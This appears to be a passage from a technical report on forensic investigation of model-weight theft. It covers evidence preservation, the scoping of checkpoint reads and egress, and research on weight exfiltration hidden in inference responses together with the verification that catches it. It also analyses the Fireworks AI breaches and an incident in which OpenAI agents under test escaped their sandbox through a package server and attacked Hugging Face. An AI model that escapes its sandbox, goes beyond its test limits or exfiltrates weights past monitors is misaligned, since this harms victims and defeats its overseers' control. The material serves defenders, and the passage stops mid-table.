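Most large clusters run jobs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and share the host's operating system. A scheduler decides which machine runs each container. Konduri (2026) wrote in *Memory Forensics Beyond the Endpoint* that cloud systems create and destroy containers in seconds, and that his cloud investigations have depended most on whether he could preserve live evidence before it vanished. This is one practitioner's view on a forensic software vendor's blog, but the way containers work supports it.

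Routine cleanup on GPU clusters destroys evidence. A container's files come in read-only layers with one writable layer on top. An intruder's script or tool normally lands in the writable layer, which the system deletes when it removes the container. When a job ends or a container fails a health check, the scheduler may remove the container and start a clean replacement on another machine. Kubernetes, the most widely used open-source system for running containers across a cluster, keeps its own record of cluster events for one hour by default. Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers, can run a clean-up script after each job, and operators use such scripts to kill stray processes, empty temporary folders and check or reset GPUs.

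Responders first have to keep the scheduler from disturbing a suspect node, and the commands for this are easy to confuse. In Slurm, draining a node blocks new work and lets the current job finish. In Kubernetes, "drain" also evicts the containers already on the node, which responders want to keep, so the safe command is "cordon", which only blocks new work. A playbook should give the exact command for each cluster. It should also cover the clean-up script, which will otherwise run as soon as the current job ends.

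Container checkpointing, which is unrelated to training checkpoints, can save a running container before that happens. An open-source Linux tool called CRIU briefly freezes a group of processes, writes their memory, open files and connection state to disk, and can then let them continue. Kubernetes has offered a forensic feature based on CRIU since 2022. Investigators can search the resulting archive, or restart the container in an isolated laboratory and watch what it does. The archive leaves out the host's own memory and everything in other containers, so it misses an intruder who has already broken out of the container.

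CRIU cannot read GPU memory by itself. Since 2024, Nvidia has provided a utility, cuda-checkpoint, that pauses a process's work on the GPU and moves its GPU memory into host memory, where CRIU can save it. The server needs enough free RAM to hold the data. The utility works on one visible process at a time, so it would miss the ownerless GPU tasks that Balzarotti and his co-authors created. Freezing one node of a large training job stalls the others, and whether to accept that is a separate decision for the developer. Nobody appears to have published a forensic test of either tool on a frontier-scale training run.

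### How long it takes to copy a node

A training node with eight 141 GB GPUs and 2 TB of host memory has about 3.1 TB of memory in total, 1.13 TB of it on the GPUs. A 25-gigabit-per-second link carries at most 3.1 GB per second, so copying that memory takes about 17 minutes at full speed. A thousand such nodes hold about 3.1 petabytes.

The nodes could all send at once, but the evidence store limits how quickly their data can be saved. A store that writes 100 GB per second, which is fast, can keep up with 32 nodes, so the full thousand would take nearly nine hours. Training networks are often much faster than 25 gigabits per second, but a faster link would speed up only a single node's transfer, not the evidence store.

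Memory also keeps changing while the tool copies it. If a training step takes ten seconds, the job updates its weights about 36 times while the GPU portion of one node crosses the link, so the copy would mix data from different moments. *A Scenario-based Quality Assessment of Memory Acquisition Tools and its Investigative Implications* (Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues, 2025) tested four tools for copying host memory, and the images from all four contained internal contradictions. In one scenario, where someone had opened a picture file, three of the tools captured the file in 45 to 49 of 100 attempts. The fourth captured it in 99, but its images contained the most contradictions. These were desktop tools, and a busy server with 2 TB of memory is unlikely to be easier to copy accurately. The absence of a file or key from a memory image is therefore weak evidence that it was never there.

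A developer cannot copy every node, and choosing which ones to copy at random works badly. If an intruder is on five nodes out of a thousand, a random sample of 32 has only about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would require sampling about 450 nodes.

A better plan is to collect a small amount of data from every node and full images from a few. Nodes that do the same job run nearly identical software, so a program that appears on only five of 1,000 nodes stands out. The small collection might include running processes, open connections, loaded driver modules and fingerprints of every running program. At 100 MB per node, the whole cluster produces 100 GB. Responders can then take full images of the nodes that look unusual, the node behind the unexplained read, and the login servers that the suspect account passed through. They should also image two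 or three ordinary nodes for comparison.

This plan is vulnerable to malware with administrator rights, which can falsify the lists. Responders can catch some falsified lists by comparing each node's list of connections with flow records from the network switches, which an intruder on the node may not control. A connection that appears in the switch records but not in the node's list is one of the better reasons to take a full image.

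### Storage that is too large to copy

A training cluster usually keeps its checkpoints on a parallel file system, such as Lustre, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. Copying a 100-petabyte file system at 100 GB per second would take over 11 days. Copying 30 TB of local drives from a single node would take about two and a half hours over a 25-gigabit link. Investigators therefore have to freeze most of the stored data where it is and copy only selected parts.

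A snapshot preserves the state of the file system at one moment by keeping the old version of any data that users later change or delete. It takes almost no space at first and grows as they change or delete files. Lustre can take snapshots if its servers use ZFS for storage, as some do, but sites without snapshot support may have to copy the important folders instead. A snapshot can't recover what an intruder deleted before it was taken. A storage administrator can usually delete snapshots, so they offer little protection against an insider in that role.

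The metadata (each file's name, size, owner, timestamps and location) is small enough to copy in full. At about one kilobyte per file, the metadata for a billion files takes up one terabyte. Responders should copy it before they open any files, because reading a file can change its last-access time and erase a trace of the thief. They should also copy the storage servers' access logs to a separate system, since the logs will help establish who opened a checkpoint.

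Then someone has to stop the automatic deletion, which usually happens in several places:

- training code that keeps only the last few checkpoints;
- rules that clear temporary storage after a set number of days;
- log systems that overwrite old entries;
- backups that expire.

Halting all checkpoint deletion could fill the storage and crash the training run. If a job saves a 30 TB checkpoint every four hours, keeping them all adds 180 TB a day. A reasonable compromise is to keep every checkpoint that existed during the suspected dwell time and let the system delete newer ones after recording a fingerprint of each. The developer can then recognise an exact copy that turns up later, even if it no longer has the original.

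The hold should extend well beyond the training cluster. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that AI systems leave at every stage from planning to operation. It puts the stages in no order, because investigators might otherwise ignore one that seems unrelated to the crime. The traces include backups, version histories, monitoring data, records of transfers between compute nodes and, where a company rents its hardware, usage logs. Suppliers hold some of this evidence and need to be asked quickly to preserve it, before it expires under their own retention rules.

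Staeves and colleagues also list provenance markings, such as an odd, artificial piece of data that a developer has trained a model to memorise. If a suspicious model reproduces it, that supports a claim of theft only if the developer can show that it planted the marking before the theft. The developer's records of any markings therefore belong in the evidence store from the first day.

### Hashes and the chain of custody

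The chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence and when, which the developer uses to show that nobody altered it. It depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Any change to a file produces a different hash. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators with full access hash and sign the weights and datasets, take snapshots of checkpoints and record how each model came from earlier ones. They note that established standards for digital evidence, including NIST's SP 800-86 and ISO/IEC 27037, cover custody but don't describe weights or checkpoints in detail.

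Hashing a large checkpoint takes planning. If one processor core hashes 2 GB per second, a 5.6 TB file takes about 47 minutes. Developers normally split checkpoints into many files, so responders can hash the files in parallel on different machines and then hash the list of results. The work is easier still if the training system hashes each checkpoint when saving it. The developer then has hashes from before the intrusion, which are more useful as evidence than any calculated afterwards.

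A memory image needs more documentation than a file because the running machine's memory keeps changing, so nobody can repeat the capture to check it. A hash can show that the image hasn't changed since the capture, but not that the capture was accurate. The custody record should give the tool and its version, the start and finish times, any error in the machine's clock, and the names of the person who took the image and a witness. Keeping the hashes where storage administrators can't edit them, such as with outside lawyers, protects the record against tampering by an insider.

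The evidence can itself contain the weights, which developers may overlook. Kimi K3 in its 2.8 TB form would fit in the GPU memory of three of the nodes in the example above, so full images of three servers running such a model for users could amount to a complete copy of it. Host-memory images may also contain the keys that decrypt the stored files. The evidence store needs the same protection as the original weights and an entry in the inventory of copies. When outside specialists or government agencies ask for evidence, the developer can usually start with logs, process lists, hashes and the suspicious programs. If they need a full memory image, they should examine it on the developer's premises.

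A partner's cloud complicates custody further, because the provider's staff make the copies and send them to the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list chain of custody across organisational boundaries among the problems that researchers have barely addressed. A developer can fill part of the gap with a contract that requires the provider to suspend deletion within an hour of a call, hash each item before sending it, and name everyone who handled it. Without such terms, the developer may receive a disk image several days later with no record of when the provider made it.

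## Working out whether a multi-terabyte checkpoint left, and how much of it

Once responders have copied the logs somewhere the intruder can't alter them, investigators can start scoping, which means finding out which systems and files the intruder reached and what the intruder took. For a checkpoint, they list every copy, find out who read each one, look for places inside the network where the files piled up, and then compare the reads with the data that left the network.

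### Finding every copy

The developer's inventory gives investigators a first list of the checkpoint's copies, but staff also make copies that nobody records. File sizes can help investigators find these. A 12 TB checkpoint split into 512 equal parts has files of about 23.4 GB each, and investigators can search the file system's metadata for files with exactly the same number of bytes. This finds copies that someone renamed or moved, and matching hashes confirm them.

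A search for exact copies of the checkpoint files misses copies that someone merged, compressed or converted to a lower-precision number format. Investigators should therefore also list every file above a few gigabytes that no team or job claims. In cloud storage, the list should include old versions of deleted files, disk snapshots and backups. It should also cover the inference servers, because copying the weights from a server's memory leaves no trace in the shared storage logs.

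### What storage systems record about a read

Most storage systems can record who opened a file, but few do so until an administrator turns the feature on.

| Record | What it shows about a read | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Lustre change log | User, machine, file and time of each opening | Off; "open" events need adding separately |
| Lustre job statistics | Bytes each job read from each storage server | Off; once on, Lustre drops a job's figures after 10 idle minutes |
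| IBM Storage Scale file audit log | User, process, machine, file and time of each opening and closing | Off until enabled for a file system |
| Amazon S3 object events in CloudTrail | Account, network address, object, time and bytes sent | Off |
| Google Cloud Storage data access log | Account, network address, object and time | Off |
| Azure Blob Storage resource log | Account or key type, network address, object and time | Off until an administrator chooses where to send it |

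The Lustre change log mainly serves backup and indexing software, which tracks changes, so by default it records only the creation, renaming, alteration and deletion of files. A thief who opens a checkpoint only to read it leaves no entry, so a missing entry does not rule out theft. Even with "open" events added, the log contains no byte counts, because a metadata server writes it while file contents travel directly between the storage servers and the reading machine. Lustre's job statistics include byte counts, but investigators can use them only if the developer's monitoring system collected them before Lustre discarded them.

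Storage Scale, IBM's parallel file system, has a more complete audit log and keeps it for a year by default, which helps when the dwell time is long.

Cloud providers probably leave read logging off because of its volume and cost. Amazon also offers an older kind of S3 log, but delivers it on a best-effort basis, so a missing entry proves little. Amazon does record requests to its key management service by default. If the developer encrypted its weights with a key held there, the log shows who asked to decrypt them, even if read logging was off. One request can cover many files, so these entries show access but not volume. Amazon's free event history also goes back only 90 days.

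Logging every read across a training cluster produces an enormous number of entries, so it is reasonable that read logging is off by default. However, Storage Scale and S3 both let an administrator log only chosen areas, and checkpoint folders are a small part of the whole. A developer should log reads of those folders even if it logs reads nowhere else.

A developer that had none of this switched on can fall back on performance graphs. Reading 12 TB at 10 GB per second takes 20 minutes, and a monitoring system that samples storage traffic every minute will show a plateau of that length. The graph shows when someone read a lot of data, but not who read it or which files they opened. Last-access times, if the system keeps them, can date the latest read of each file.

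### Telling a scheduled read from a theft

Training jobs load checkpoints after a crash, evaluation jobs load them to test the model, and conversion jobs load them to merge their pieces or shrink them for deployment. Investigators separate these reads from a theft by matching the storage records to the job scheduler's records. Slurm's accounting database, for example, keeps each job's owner, machines, and start and end times.

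Investigators look for a job that explains each read: the user and machine should match, the read should fall within the job's run, and the volume should be plausible. A read fails this check if the user had no job running or the scheduler had assigned the machine to someone else. The pattern of reads also helps. When a training run restarts on 512 machines, each one reads its own part, about 23 GB of a 12 TB checkpoint, within minutes of the start. A single machine reading all 512 parts in turn doesn't fit that pattern, but a conversion job also reads this way, so the pattern alone doesn't prove theft.

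The volume check catches some reads that pass the other tests. A job that loads a 12 TB checkpoint once should read about 12 TB, and one that restarts twice should read about 36 TB. If the counters for the restarted job show 48 TB, something inside it read the checkpoint another time, and investigators can look into what it was. The check needs byte counts, so it matters whether someone saved the job statistics.

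An insider can submit a real job that trains or tests a model and also copies the files, so the user, machine and time will all match. Slurm can store each submitted script, which would expose the extra step, but administrators have to enable that. Otherwise investigators depend on the volume check, the container image the job ran, and whatever the job wrote to disk.

A stolen credential poses the same problem in a cloud account. Investigators can compare the account's activity with its usual network address, hours and read volume. This is easiest for service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, because their activity changes so little.

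### Following the files to a staging point

Intruders often gather files in one place, called a staging point, before sending them out. Few machines have several terabytes free, which narrows the search. Investigators look for sudden rises in disk usage, raised storage quotas, new storage areas in the cloud accounts, and large files that appeared and vanished between two snapshots. Converting or compressing the checkpoint also takes computing time, which can appear in the job records as a job with no apparent purpose.

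Traffic between machines inside the cluster is harder to follow. Many training clusters use InfiniBand, a fast network whose equipment counts the bytes passing through each port but doesn't normally produce flow records. The counts can show that a machine received an extra 12 TB, though on a busy training network that may be a small share of the day's traffic.

One cloud account can copy files directly to another at the same provider without the data crossing the developer's gateway, so teams that watch only their own network can miss the transfer. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists this as its own technique, transfer to a cloud account. The provider keeps a record of commands, which investigators have to search for copies to accounts the developer doesn't own and for disk snapshots shared outside the company.

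### Matching the reads with egress

A model with 1 trillion parameters has 1 TB of weights at one byte each. A training checkpoint that stores each weight, plus the two extra numbers Adam keeps for it, at four bytes per number needs 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB.

| | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Packets sampled at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | About 670,000 |
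| Training checkpoint, 12 bytes per parameter | 12 TB | 27 hours | 2.7 hours | About 8 million |

The last column concerns flow records from busy routers, which examine only a sample of packets because examining all of them would be too much work. A full-sized packet on an ordinary network is 1,500 bytes, so 1 TB takes about 670 million packets. A router that samples 1 in 1,000 records about 670,000 of them, and the investigator multiplies by 1,000 to estimate the total. The relative random error is about one over the square root of the number of samples. Here that is about 1 in 820, or 0.12%, which is a little over 1 GB. The usual 95% range is plus or minus twice that.

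Packet headers and retransmissions cause larger errors. Headers take up at least 40 bytes of each packet, so the traffic is about 3% larger than the files, and resending lost packets adds more. An investigator who looks for a transfer of exactly 1 TB may therefore reject the right one. If the thief sent the files unaltered, a match within about 5% is a sensible test. All of this also depends on surviving flow records, which many companies keep for only a few weeks.

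Because encryption normally hides what was sent and volume alone doesn't identify a file, a convincing match also needs timing and a path. If one machine read all 512 parts of a checkpoint on a Saturday night, began sending data to an unknown address a few minutes later, and stopped at 12.4 TB, few innocent explanations remain. The main one is a backup or a copy to a second site, which the developer's staff can confirm or rule out with a phone call.

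The amount of data read and the amount sent out often don't match, but they still limit how much of the checkpoint could have left. Suppose a suspect account read 9 TB of a 12 TB checkpoint made up of 4 TB of weights and 8 TB of optimizer data, and unexplained egress during the dwell time totals 1.4 TB. The account can't have sent out everything it read in its original form. It could have sent about a third of the weights at full precision, or all of them if someone first reduced each weight from four bytes to one. Investigators would then check whether the 9 TB included all the weight files and look for signs of conversion at the staging points. Until they know, executives should assume that a complete working copy may have left, although the full training state probably did not.

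### Slow, split and physical removal

Each inference above gets weaker if the copy left over a long period, in pieces or on a physical device.

A slow transfer makes timing less useful as evidence and the volume harder to notice. One terabyte spread over 90 days is about 11 GB a day, or about 1% of the traffic on a link that normally carries 1 TB a day. That is well within ordinary variation, so an alarm based on daily totals will not sound. The sampled packets still add up to the same 670,000, and an investigator can recover the volume by totaling traffic by destination over the whole period, but only with 90 days of records. The read from storage may also still be visible, because the thief may have copied the checkpoint quickly before sending it out slowly.

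If an attacker splits a transfer among many destinations or machines, investigators can no longer match one read to one flow. Sampling still measures the pieces fairly well, since a 1 GB piece leaves about 670 sampled packets, enough to estimate its size to within about 4%. It is harder to tell which pieces belong together, especially if they went to large cloud services that employees also use. Investigators can group flows by the sending machine or account instead of by destination, which works better when fewer machines could reach the weights.

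A single hard disk can hold the 12 TB checkpoint, and physically removing it leaves no outbound network traffic to match. Investigators can still examine evidence of the read, the operating system's record of a drive being attached, door and camera records, and the inventory of disks, including those waiting for repair or destruction. At 250 MB per second, writing 1 TB to a hard disk takes a little over an hour and writing 12 TB takes more than 13 hours, which gives investigators a period to compare with the door records.

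Read records are the strongest evidence in all three cases, because any copy taken from storage starts with a read. A developer that can set up good logging in only one place should probably choose the storage system over the network gateway.

### Two bounds from research on exfiltration

The calculation above assumes that a thief has to move about a terabyte. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far compression could reduce that volume. Their attacker is a skilled, long-term intruder who already has the unencrypted weights on an inference server, has no physical access, and must send everything out through the service's responses to users. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic and has a fixed daily chance of noticing the attack.

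Developers usually compress a model by a factor of two to four so that it still runs efficiently. A thief can compress it more, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run until further training has repaired it. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then repaired it by training on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.6%. They call this 16-fold compression, but going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

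If that ratio held for a model with 1 trillion parameters, a complete copy would be about 144 GB and would take under 20 minutes to transfer at 1 Gbit/s. The 1.4 TB of unexplained egress in the example could contain nine such copies.

It is uncertain whether it does hold. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on tests of a repaired model. Their experiment on the larger Qwen2-7B went less well. At 1.52 bits per weight and after a much shorter repair, it scored 48.5 on MMLU, compared with 34.0 for the best existing method and around 70 for the original model. An investigator can use 144 GB as a cautious floor, below which a complete and useful copy is unlikely but not impossible. Smaller totals warrant the same caution if the thief belongs to a state service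 with plenty of computing power for repairs.

Sending less data also lowers the defender's chance of catching the thief. With a 1% chance of detection each day, a 160-day transfer would go unnoticed about 20% of the time. Cutting the volume 16-fold shortens the transfer to 10 days, which would go unnoticed about 90% of the time. A fixed daily chance is a simplification, since alarms depend on what the intruder does, but the direction of the effect is right. Brown and colleagues also tested watermarks hidden in the weights, which would help a developer recognise a stolen copy later. They found that the watermarks needed few resources and were reasonably robust, and preferred them to their other defences.

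*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same route from the defender's side. The attacker controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The developer can't block inference traffic, often hundreds of gigabytes a day, because it has to reach users. But a language model generates text by a known procedure, and an answer that carries hidden data must depart from that procedure somewhere.

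Rinberg and colleagues' defence uses a separate, trusted server to repeat the calculation. Given the prompt, the answer and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), the server estimates how likely each token would be if the model had run without tampering. Tiny rounding differences between runs sometimes change a token, so the researchers measured how much variation is normal and flagged answers outside that range. Checking an answer takes less compute than writing one, because the server can process the whole text in one pass.

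The method was tested on open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it limited the hidden information to under 0.5% of the traffic. For a 1 TB model on a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day, this limit raises the minimum time to steal the weights through that route from about one day to over 200 days.

Three things limit what an investigator can conclude from this. First, the two papers' results work against each other. At 0.5% of 1,000 GB a day, an attacker gets 5 GB daily, and a 144 GB compressed copy would take 29 days to leave, so a developer shouldn't count on the figure of 200. Second, the false-alarm rate is unclear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10⁻² (one in 100) in their summary but as 10⁻² per cent (one in 10,000) in their list of results. For every million honest items checked, that is the difference between 10,000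 false alarms and 100. Third, the bound covers only model responses, so it doesn't apply to a thief who uses an ordinary network connection. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

Investigators can run the check after an incident only if they have the prompts, answers and seeds, and a developer that deletes customers' conversations promptly will not have them. If the check was already running, it gives investigators an upper limit on how much left through the model's answers. For thirty days of dwell time at 5 GB a day, that limit is 150 GB, and investigators can concentrate on other routes.

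### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

The Fireworks AI breaches show how long scoping takes. Fireworks, an American company with over 10,000 customers, runs open-weight AI models for other businesses. Its own account of the breaches is a security bulletin, revised on 9 November 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the bulletin and an advisory from Notion, which makes workspace software. *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (Infobae, 2026) follows the advisory's chronology day by day. *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* (Gil) describes Uber's legal notices, which add details about part of October.

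| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers a breach in which someone used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts |
| 9 October | Fireworks reports the incident and notifies Uber |
| 13 October | Uber determines that the intruders reached its data, including drivers' personal information |
| 23 October | A cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines suffers an incident |
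| 24 October | An intruder uses the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and runs an unauthorised program there; Fireworks detects it the same day |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers reached a small set of data, apparently synthetic |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks and deletes all its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved |
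| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final set, which includes transcripts of Notion users' chats with its AI assistant |
| 9 November | Fireworks revises its bulletin; Notion contacts affected customers |
| 11 November | Notion revokes access keys it found inside affected users' messages |

At first Fireworks said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or inference traffic, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The only known loss then was stored secrets, such as keys used in evaluation jobs. The November bulletin added account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". The public statement that model files were affected came 34 days after the first breach was discovered. Uber took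 four days to find that its drivers' data were involved. State filings covered 7,870 drivers in three states, and Inc. Russia, a business magazine, later put the number Uber was notifying at nearly 150,000.

Fireworks' early "no evidence" statement may have been accurate at the time, but it was based on three days of searching, and customers couldn't tell how much of the storage the search had covered. A developer in that position could say which systems it had checked and which it hadn't.

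The intruders probably reached unfinished customer models. The bulletin's wording supports this, and Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, links that wording to the early October breach. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* and Inc. Russia go further and list model weights among the compromised data, which is compatible with the bulletin because an incomplete model would presumably include weights. But "impact" could mean that someone listed the files, opened them or copied them out, and the published accounts don't specify which. Claims Journal also cites an unnamed person who said that the 24 October breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, but a file count without sizes is of little use to an investigator.

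These are unlikely to be frontier weights. Fireworks' customers mostly use open-weight models, so an unfinished model there is probably a customer's partly trained variant of one. Companies often store such a variant as an add-on file of a few gigabytes or less. That is far too small for the egress arithmetic to detect, so investigators would need records of file reads to determine whether it left.

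In Notion's case, the main question was which copies of its data existed. Fireworks said that its inference service, which by default keeps no data, was unaffected. Notion said that Fireworks had agreed by contract not to retain its data, and its advisory doesn't explain why the transcripts were in storage. A model developer whose partner promises to hold no copy of the weights should ask to see the storage listing. Notion deleted its data on 3 November, when it still believed that the intruders had seen only test data. The deletion prevented further theft but could have destroyed evidence of what had been stored. Fireworks still identified the affected data five days later, so it must have kept other records.

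The coding company Cursor had to trace the damage beyond Fireworks' systems. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used a stolen key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks to copy a storage area the two companies shared. It held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, some of which contained passwords or keys. These gave the attacker access to several other Cursor systems. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of a popular extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it remained for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received the affected versions.

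The first copy would have appeared in Cursor's storage system as an authorized read by a partner. Scoping therefore has to cover partners' keys and the contents of everything those keys opened.

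## Reconstructing the intrusion, and what can no longer be established

Scoping produces separate findings, such as an unusual read of a checkpoint on one night and a large transfer on another. Investigators reconstruct the intrusion by putting these findings in order, testing which explanation fits them, and stating how confident they are in each part of the account. Some gaps will remain however good the work is.

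### Building a timeline from partial records

Investigators first need to correct the clocks, because machines rarely agree on the time. Suppose a login server records a session starting at 02:14:10, and the storage system records that session's first request at 02:11:50. Nobody can make a request before logging in, so the storage clock must be at least 2 minutes 20 seconds behind the login server's. Without a correction, the request seems to come before the login and looks like someone else's work. To make the correction, investigators need an anchor, which is an event that two systems recorded under the same session number, address or file hash.

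Each entry in the timeline should separate what a system recorded from what investigators infer from it, because the inferences will change. It should also list anyone who could have altered the record, such as an intruder with administrator rights on the machine that stored it.

Investigators then search all the logs for every suspicious account, address and file hash they have found. This usually turns up more, so they repeat the search until it finds nothing new. The earliest trace shows only that the intruder had entered by that date. If the flow records go back 30 days and the first suspicious connection is 29 days old, the intruder probably arrived earlier. The timeline should also mark the periods for which no records survive, so that executives don't mistake missing records for a lack of activity.

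### Testing rival explanations

Investigators tend to settle on the first explanation that fits. They can guard against this by listing the alternatives early and asking what evidence would count against each one.

| Explanation | What fits it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Login from an unfamiliar network; new accounts or malware | Every action came from the owner's usual laptop, inside the office |
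| Insider | The owner's own device; a drive attached that night | The owner was on a flight; other people's accounts behaved the same way |
| Misconfigured job | The same read on earlier nights; data went to a company address | Someone deleted logs; data went to an unknown address |
| AI agent | An agent was running on that machine, and its transcript contains the commands | The activity continued after the agent's run had ended |

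Evidence is most useful when it is common under one explanation and rare under another. Suppose investigators think an insider is three times as likely as an outsider with a stolen password, then find a login from a foreign network. They would expect such a login in 60% of password thefts and 6% of insider cases, so finding it multiplies the odds of an outsider by ten, from 1:3 to 10:3, which is a probability of about 77%. The percentages are guesses, but writing them down lets a colleague dispute them.

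An AI agent is the hardest suspect to distinguish from legitimate activity because it usually starts as a harmless job. It runs on approved machines with approved credentials, which it may share with thousands of other agents.

Investigators should assign confidence to each finding rather than to the case as a whole, because they may be nearly certain that an account read the weights but have no idea who was using it.

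### "No evidence of exfiltration" and evidence of none

A finding of "no evidence of exfiltration" is only weak evidence that the weights were not stolen, unless the search would probably have found a theft. Let p be the probability of theft as estimated before the search, and c the probability that a theft would have left a surviving trace that investigators would recognise.

Take 1,000 incidents with p = 0.3, so that 300 are thefts and 700 are not. If c is 0.8, 240 of the thefts leave a trace and 60 don't. A search that finds nothing must therefore come from one of 760 incidents, 60 of which were thefts, so the probability of theft is about 8%. If c is 0.2, 240 of the thefts leave no trace and the probability is 240 out of 940, or about 26%, barely below where it started. The general formula, which assumes that investigators never mistake something innocent for a trace, is:

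p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If the probability of theft was 30% before the search, a clean search brings it below 1% only if the search had about a 98% chance of detecting a theft. Few developers could claim that, because detection depends on several conditions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that logging was on for the copy in question, a 70% chance that the logs go back far enough, a 90% chance that nobody altered them, and an 80% chance that the search would recognise the theft. Multiplying these gives about a 45% chance of detection, so a clean search would lower the probability of theft only from 30% to 19%.

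c also depends on who the thief is. Suppose that 200 of the 300 thefts are by criminals, who leave a trace 90% of the time, and 100 are by a state service that leaves one 20% of the time. A clean search then leaves 20 criminal thefts and 80 state thefts among 800 incidents. The probability of theft falls from 30% to 12.5%, but the state's share of the undetected thefts rises from a third to four fifths. A developer that finds nothing should therefore worry less about theft overall, but consider a state service the more likely thief if one did occur.

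Investigators have evidence that no weights were exfiltrated only if they have a record that would have shown the transfer. A public statement would be more useful than Fireworks AI's early one if it said, for example, that investigators checked read logs for 41 of 44 copies over 90 days, found no unexplained reads, and have no logs for the other three.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

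Agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face to get material connected with the test. This was not a theft of model weights, but the case matters here because Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team all published reconstructions of the intrusion, based on partly different evidence.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests agents on finding and exploiting software flaws. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server. Agents broke through Artifactory to the internet and took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left unsecured. They used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face's production systems.

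#### Detection and evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credited the discovery to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. The company gave a fuller and less flattering account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to an IT company's summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools had produced signals, but nothing raised their severity or connected them while the attack was running. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday 11 July, and their last recovered action came on Monday afternoon, after staff had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting to page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

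Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that, while stopping the intrusion, staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the application on Modal, then matched them with records from Hugging Face's processing servers and public interface. An attacker's logs are valuable but may contain decoys or omissions, so an entry is much stronger evidence if it also appears in the victim's records. Investigators of a weight theft will seldom have such logs, because a careful thief won't leave them on a machine investigators can reach.

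The agents also stored files in public Hugging Face repositories. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) describes a monitoring service that had catalogued 544 of these files and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen data. The files came from less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. They provide a check on the official accounts, which depend on what the logging systems kept.

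#### AI analysis and the models that refused

Seventeen thousand actions are too many to read by hand. Even the 6,280 clusters would take one person more than five working weeks to read at two minutes each. Hugging Face gave the logs to AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days.

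Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines so that no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

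The switch made a large difference to the findings. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted the data they sent out. Investigators found the rest in the same logs after working out the encryption key with the model's help. In the formula, c therefore depends on the search as much as on the logging. A team that stopped at the plain search would have left three quarters of the stolen credentials in use.

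A frontier developer can run one of its own models without the customer-facing filters, but someone has to approve this and set it up before an incident. Running the model locally matters even more in a weight theft, because memory images may contain the weights. If one of the developer's agents may have been involved, it is safer to use a model from another family for the analysis.

AI analysis also introduces errors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relied heavily on what it called "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It merged two categories of agent behaviour because its classifier confused them so often. A quick safeguard is to have people check a random sample. If they check 300 clusters and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below about 1%. At two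 minutes per cluster, the check takes ten hours.

#### How long it took to identify OpenAI's agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model drove it or who ran it. OpenAI published the rest of the chronology in a technical report in August.

| Date | What responders did or learned |
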